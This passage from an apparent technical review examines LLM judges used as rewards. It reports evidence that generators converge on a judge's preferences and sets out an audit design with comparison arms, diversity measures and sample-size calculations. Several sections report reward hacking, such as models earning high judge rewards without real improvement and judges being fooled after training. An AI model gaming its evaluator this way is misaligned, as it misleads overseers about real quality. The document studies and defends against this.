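Scores before execution were also poor predictors of scores after execution within each group. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between the two was −0.09 for overall scores and −0.32 for excitement scores. Among the human ideas, it was 0.16 for overall scores and 0.21 for excitement scores. With so few ideas and such noisy reviews, the study could have missed a modest positive relationship.

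The plans that Goel and colleagues' experts preferred might still succeed. Those experts compared two model-written plans for the same goal, and execution might lower both scores equally. But the trained model's plans did worst on feasibility, and the researchers in Si and colleagues' study had to cut overambitious experiments.

### Judge scores and executed outcomes

Current judges can match expert opinion of unexecuted ideas fairly well. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for a sample of 72 ideas had a 0.59 correlation with experts' scores, about as high as the experts' agreement with each other. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), however, 14 judges matched experts' overall preferences between proposals only 60% to 73% of the time, and they did worst on feasibility. Even a judge that matched the experts perfectly would repeat their mistakes about what will work.

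Software agents allow a more direct test because they can carry out their plans with few resources. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-4-26B scored agents' plans from 0 to 3. The agents then attempted 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated environment, using four planning methods.

| Way of planning | DeepSeek-V4: plan score | DeepSeek-V4: tasks completed | Qwen3.6: plan score | Qwen3.6: tasks completed |
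|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Revised after each step | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Divided into subgoals | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Several plans tried, best attempt kept | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |

For both models, the plans with the lowest scores led to the most completed tasks. Much of that success probably came from having several attempts, which the judge could not see in the plan. It is fairer to compare individual tasks within one way of planning. In that comparison, the correlation between plan score and success ranged from −0.06 to 0.18, so the score barely predicted success. This may be partly because most of the average scores were close to the maximum of 3, which left the judge little room to separate good plans from bad ones.

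An agent may also ignore its plan, and then a judge can't predict success from the plan. When Oota and colleagues gave plans to a general-purpose agent without enforcing them, these two models followed the steps in order in only about a quarter of ALFWorld tasks.

A small pilot had a different result. In *VReAct* (2026), a judge rejected all five plans. Only one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan got the right answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without one. The rejections seem to have been right, but a judge that rejected every plan regardless of quality would have given the same verdicts.

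The strongest evidence that models can predict outcomes comes from *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026). In October, the researchers gave five models the current code for a machine learning task, its score and a proposed change, and asked for the new score. They compared the predictions with the measured results of 269 such changes. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted best, with a correlation of 0.70 (R² = 0.49), and correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 82% of cases. The researchers estimate that running only its top-ranked idea would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea, compared with 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest model. They found no self-preference.

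These predictions were easier than judging a research plan. The models usually saw the exact code change, and each run took at most 15 minutes. The researchers had also requested that half of the ideas make the score worse, which probably made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart than in a loop where every idea is meant to help. But Bansal and colleagues also asked the models to predict a measurable result, while a judge using a typical rubric assesses whether a plan is thorough or novel.

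Asking a judge to score novelty may favour the wrong ideas. *HindSight* (2026) compared a judge's scores with how well ideas matched research published later, and ideas with higher novelty scores tended to match less well. An original idea would also match poorly, so this result doesn't prove that the judge was wrong.

### Complicated plans and simple ideas

Goel and colleagues did not measure whether the trained model's plans became more alike, but one of their results could point to a common template. The model trained on medical goals also improved by a relative 15% on machine learning goals, and did better on the preprints than the model trained on preprints. The researchers conclude that training teaches what is generally desirable in a plan. It could also teach a format that the judges reward in every field. Comparing plans for unrelated goals before and after training would help distinguish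 these explanations.

Plans can also converge when no judge is involved. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes training a model to propose machine learning ideas and rewarding it based on the results when an automated system ran them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the generator was again Qwen3-30B, that ideas that failed to run received no reward, and that the average reward rose but the highest did not. According to *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), the model converged on simple ideas because ideas that needed longer reasoning more often failed to run.

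The researchers tried to restore variety by penalising ideas that shared too many words with earlier ones, but the penalty did not markedly improve the rewards. A shared template in a set of plans is therefore not enough to show that a judge caused it. The direction of the change is more informative. Models of the same type and size drifted towards complicated plans when a judge supplied the reward and towards simple ideas when execution did. The tasks differed, but in each case the models moved towards outputs that easily earned reward.

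## Designing an evaluation that detects convergence on the judge

When a judge's score rises, the outputs may be better, or they may only suit the judge. An audit can tell these apart by separately tracking changes in the judge's score, in quality on a reference measure, and in how similar the outputs are to each other. Convergence on the judge would appear as a rise in score and similarity without a matching gain in quality.

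In an invented example, a company uses a language model to answer customers' emails, and a reviewer agent comments on each draft before the model revises it. The judge accepts 70% of the first drafts and 90% of the revised ones. Human raters read 200 of each without knowing which version they are reading, and accept 60% of the first drafts and 61% of the revised ones.

### Comparison arms

An *arm*, a term borrowed from clinical trials, is a set of outputs produced in one particular way. Every arm should use the same tasks, starting model and sampling settings.

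| Arm | How it produces outputs | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | No revision | The outputs were already this acceptable, or this alike |
| Revision without feedback | The same number of rewrites, with only a request to improve | Rewriting alone caused the change |
| Loop with a different judge | The same loop, with a judge from another model family | The loop would have had this effect with any judge |
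| Loop rewarded by the reference measure | The same loop, with known answers or tests supplying the reward | Any reward would have had this effect |

The second arm is easy to leave out, and several of the experiments on essays and papers lacked it. Suppose the company's model rewrites its emails without any comments, and the judge accepts 84% of the results. Rewriting alone would then account for 14 of the 20 points, and the comments for 6. The equivalent in a best-of-n loop is to pick a candidate at random, and in training it is to shuffle the judge's scores among the candidates.

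The third arm is most useful if both judges score the outputs of both loops. These figures are also invented:

| | Emails revised for judge A | Emails revised for judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by judge A | 90% | 80% |
| Accepted by judge B | 78% | 88% |

Each judge's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher for the emails revised for it. If one loop wrote better emails, both judges should prefer that loop's emails. If one judge were more lenient, it should accept more emails from both loops. The crossed pattern therefore suggests that each loop adapted to its own judge. This comparison can't detect a preference that the judges share, such as one for longer emails, so the company would still need human raters.

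The fourth arm is possible only where a program can check the answers. It also shows how much real improvement was available, which matters if quality stays flat in the judge's loop. Narrowing can occur in this arm too, as it did when Lee and colleagues trained a model for correct answers alone, so only narrowing beyond the amount seen here counts as evidence against the judge.

The reference measure should run throughout the loop without affecting it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes 36 training runs with seven judges. In each run, the judge supplied the only reward, and a separate checker recorded whether each answer was correct. Zhou's hidden-answer audit and the exploitation rate in the medical experiments follow the same principle.

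A second judge can also do this, but less reliably. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against small Qwen3 judges all eventually earned very high rewards. A larger held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave very low scores to the models whose training judge did not reason before scoring. Models trained against reasoning judges scored higher with the held-out judge, but their scores also declined.

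Testing on new tasks with the training judge is not enough to detect convergence on that judge. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the training judge's scores rose on held-out questions as well as training questions, which makes memorisation unlikely. But the model could still have learned a shortcut that works on every question, and the paper acknowledges that it has no comparison with human raters or other judges.

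### Measuring sameness

The simplest measure is mean pairwise distance. The developer collects several outputs for the same task from one arm, turns each into an embedding, and averages the distance between every pair. A lower average with the judge's feedback than with revision alone suggests that the judge's comments made the outputs more alike.

Material that every answer needs can hide differences between answers. Lee and colleagues found that correct solutions to the same problem typically shared 61.2% of their words, because they restated the same conditions and used the same format. On problems with more overlap than this, distance measures were much worse at distinguishing different approaches. Rewording, as described earlier, can instead make similar answers look different.

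Distance measures are also better at detecting a collapse than a partial narrowing. They usually distinguished a set of solutions that all followed one approach from a set that followed two, but were much less successful at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four.

An average can also hide clusters. Suppose 16 emails are eight copies of one template and eight of another, and the distance between the templates is 1. Of the 120 pairs, 64 contain both templates, so the mean distance is 0.53. Sixteen different emails that are all 0.5 apart have a mean of 0.50, so they would look less varied.

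Comparing outputs only within a task misses a template that spreads across tasks. If every email ends with the same apology, emails about refunds and emails about deliveries become more alike. Also measuring the average similarity between outputs for different tasks would help detect this.

A developer can also measure the spread of specific features, such as length or the number of headings or citations. Choosing features that the judge is known to favour connects any narrowing to a particular preference. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* suggests how to choose them. Before training, the researchers measured how often the generator produced each kind of flawed answer and how often the judge accepted it. Training can reinforce a flaw only if the generator produces it and the judge accepts it.

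A list of features can't reveal a change that nobody thought to measure. Spread can also mislead when the average changes. If the average email grows from 100 words to 300 and the standard deviation grows from 30 words to 60, the spread has doubled in absolute terms but fallen from 30% to 20% of the average.

For a feature that is either present or absent, a judge can increase variety before reducing it. If the share of emails with headings rises from 5% to 50%, the emails become less uniform, even though the judge is already changing them. They become more uniform only as the share approaches 100%. The audit should therefore report the average level of each feature as well as its spread.

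People can also sort the outputs for a task into groups by approach. This is closest to what most readers mean by variety, but it requires a definition of what counts as a different approach. For customer emails, two answers might count as different if they offer different remedies. Even with a definition, Lee and colleagues' annotators disagreed about a fifth of the pairs they labelled.

The number of groups depends on how many outputs people sort, so each arm needs the same number of outputs. It also depends on which outputs are eligible. Lee and colleagues counted approaches only among correct solutions, and kept only problems for which every version of their smaller model had produced at least 16 correct solutions. This makes the comparison fair but skews it towards easier problems. Raters should also sort an unlabelled mix of outputs from all arms, so that they apply the same standard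 to each.

### What 200 outputs per arm can show

In the invented example, human acceptance rose by 1 percentage point. The standard error of the difference between two independent percentages is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 200) = 0.049

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −9 to +11 points. The company therefore can't conclude that the loop failed to improve its emails. The data are compatible with a loss, but also with a real gain of 5 points, which might well be worth having.

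The same data do show that the judge overstated the improvement, since the judge–truth gap grew from 10 points to 29. Even if the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the human ones, the interval for that 19-point increase would run from about 7 to 31. It would be narrower if the judge agreed with people more often than chance.

To find out whether quality rose by 5 points, the company needs a larger sample. The usual formula, which the software library *evalci* (2026) also implements, gives the number of outputs per arm:

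n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates and δ is the difference between them. Using 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a rise from 60% to 65%, n is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 outputs per arm. With 200 per arm, the company has 80% power only for differences of about 13 points or more.

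Showing that quality did not rise takes a sample of similar size. With 1,470 outputs per arm, a measured gain of 1 point would have an interval from about −2.5 to +4.5, which excludes a gain of 5. The company should decide in advance the largest gain it will ignore, because otherwise it could choose a threshold to suit the result.

Such limits, called equivalence bounds, are part of a design by Kaplan that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts. The design also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference, and positive controls, where a known difference should show up. To audit a loop, the company could randomly split the first drafts in half for the null test and insert faults into some emails to check that the raters notice them.

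These calculations assume independent outputs, but emails about the same complaint or from the same training run tend to succeed or fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. A thousand outputs from a single training run show only how that run turned out. Another run with the same judge might turn out differently, so each arm needs several runs.

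### Pairing the arms

The company can reduce the sample by using the same customer complaints in every arm and comparing the results complaint by complaint. Some complaints are harder to answer than others, and pairing the results this way removes much of that variation from the comparison. If acceptability has a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions, pairing reduces the number of complaints needed from about 1,470 to about 730.

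That correlation is realistic for benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Human ratings might be less correlated, because raters disagree with one another. A pilot study could measure their correlation.

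The company can pair the two versions by complaint and still give them to different raters, as in the essay experiment.

Averaging the scores of several outputs per task also reduces noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the difference between two typical models must be 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

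Averaging several outputs per question works well when tests score them, because extra outputs take little work. When people score them, it is less efficient than rating more questions. In an example from Miller, raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 on a 198-question test reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, using those 1,980 ratings per arm on 1,980 different questions would reduce it to 4.2.

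### Combining human and judge verdicts

A company with a few hundred human ratings and unlimited judge verdicts can combine them. It has the judge mark a large set of outputs, then corrects the result using a smaller set that people have also rated:

estimated human acceptance = judge's acceptance on the large set + (human acceptance − judge's acceptance on the rated set)

For the revised emails, the correction is 61% − 90%, or −29 points. The method, prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's average error, whatever its cause. It also reduces noise if the judge and the raters tend to accept the same emails.

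In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculated how much a judge can reduce the number of human ratings needed. If ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts, the judge can make each human rating worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) ratings. When the judge's accuracy is no higher than the share of the generator's outputs that are acceptable, that factor can't exceed 2, however many outputs the judge marks. In their experiments, it stayed below 2 except when strong models judged a much weaker one.

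The loop in the invented example makes the judge less useful for this purpose. In the best case, the judge accepts every email that people accept. For the first drafts, ρ² could then be as high as 0.64, which would make each human rating worth up to 2.8 ratings used without the judge. For the revised emails, the judge accepts 90% while people accept only 61%. The judge rejects so few that its verdicts contain little information, so ρ² can't exceed 0.17 and each human rating would be worth at most 1.2. Even in this best case, detecting a 5-point gain would still take about 840 human ratings per arm, down from about 1,470.

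In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If GPT-5.2 and the people each chose the first answer half the time, their choices would have a correlation of about 0.37. Adding the judge's ratings would then make each human rating worth only about 1.16 human ratings used alone.

It is tempting to save ratings by measuring the judge's error once, on the first drafts, and applying the same correction to the revised ones. In a loop, this can go badly wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of good first drafts and 32.5% of bad ones, which gives its overall rate of 70%. A standard correction for these errors estimates the share of good emails as:

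(judge's acceptance − 0.325) / (0.95 − 0.325)

For the first drafts, this gives the correct 60%. For the revised emails, it gives (0.90 − 0.325) / 0.625, or 92%, although people accept only 61%. The correction counts the judge's extra approvals as real improvement because it assumes the judge is as hard to fool as before. Zhou's mathematics experiment showed that training can make an unchanged judge easier to fool, so this assumption fails in the situation the audit is meant to detect.

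*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure without a loop. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts and 33 points less accurate after a correction shared by both models. Correcting each model separately with prediction-powered inference restored Gemma's lead but overstated it at 14.9 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and in such cases Fiedler advises making weaker claims rather than searching for a better correction. An audit therefore needs human ratings of answers from every arm.

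### Dietz's argument

Even a well-designed audit may stop working once developers optimise against it. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that this is happening in search and question-answering systems. Researchers validate a judge by showing that it ranks existing systems much as people do. Developers then build similar judges into their systems, often with real benefits. Because the new systems share the judge's preferences, the validation no longer applies to them, and a leaderboard based on the judge may rank worse systems higher.

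*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment that supports the middle stage of this spiral. The experiment used UMBRELA, a judge that grades how relevant documents are to a query. UMBRELA's ranking of 60 systems originally had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking. After the systems used UMBRELA to reorder their own results, the correlation fell to 0.63, and to 0.38 among the top ten. People also thought the reordered results were better, so the systems had improved while UMBRELA had become worse at ranking them.

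Dietz argues that evaluators can't fix this convergence with better judges, because a developer can also build an ensemble of judges, a varied set of prompts or a set of predicted labels into the system and optimise against it. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a shorter version of the argument, adds that judges from different families still learn from much of the same text. Zhou's panel, for example, accepted more wrong answers once its agreement became the reward.

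The argument shows that models can be optimized against a safeguard, but not that they have been. On a public leaderboard, nobody can stop competitors from training against a known judge. A company auditing its own loop controls both the generator and the judges, so it can keep a held-out judge out of the loop. That judge may share errors with the one in the loop, but it remains useful until someone starts choosing models by its score.

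Hidden tests are harder to absorb than a method of judging alone, because a developer can copy the idea of testing code without learning which inputs the tests use. A generator that anticipates everything thorough tests will check, and writes a program that passes them, has written a correct program. Absorbing the tests does harm only if they miss something users need, or if the generator learns the particular cases and writes code that handles only those.

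Hidden answers offer weaker protection for written reports. Dietz and colleagues studied 19 report requests for which people had written lists of 10 to 20 key questions and answers without help from a language model. Their system wrote its own list for each request and sometimes guessed a hidden question. When the researchers gave it the real lists to simulate perfect guessing, the share of key facts it covered rose by 44% to 59%. When they also gave it the judge's prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

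That is a worst case, since nobody showed that a system could guess a whole list. Covering the right facts also makes a report better to some extent. But when the research team compared two of the resulting reports, its members disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, even though one had been built with the hidden lists and the judge's prompts.

Hidden tests also become less reliable with use, because each time a developer keeps the version that scores best on them, the choice reveals a little about their contents. Developers should therefore use the tests for as few choices as possible and keep some unused until the final audit. Wahi's unpassable test cases can expose a generator that has obtained the answers, but they can't detect this gradual leakage.

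Dietz concludes that every evaluation cycle needs fresh human judgments of current systems, because a system can't contain human judgment as a reusable part. That holds for new ratings, but a system can reuse old ones through a reward model trained to imitate the people who gave them. A generator can then learn to exploit whatever tastes and blind spots those people share. Rotating the raters helps with individual preferences, but not with shared ones. Ratings used for an audit should therefore never be reused as a reward.

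Fresh ratings are also expensive. If the company rates 200 new complaints per cycle in both arms, with a correlation of 0.5 between the arms, the smallest change it can reliably detect is 9 or 10 points. Pooling five cycles would reduce that to a little over 4 points, but averaging over all five could mask a decline in the latest one.
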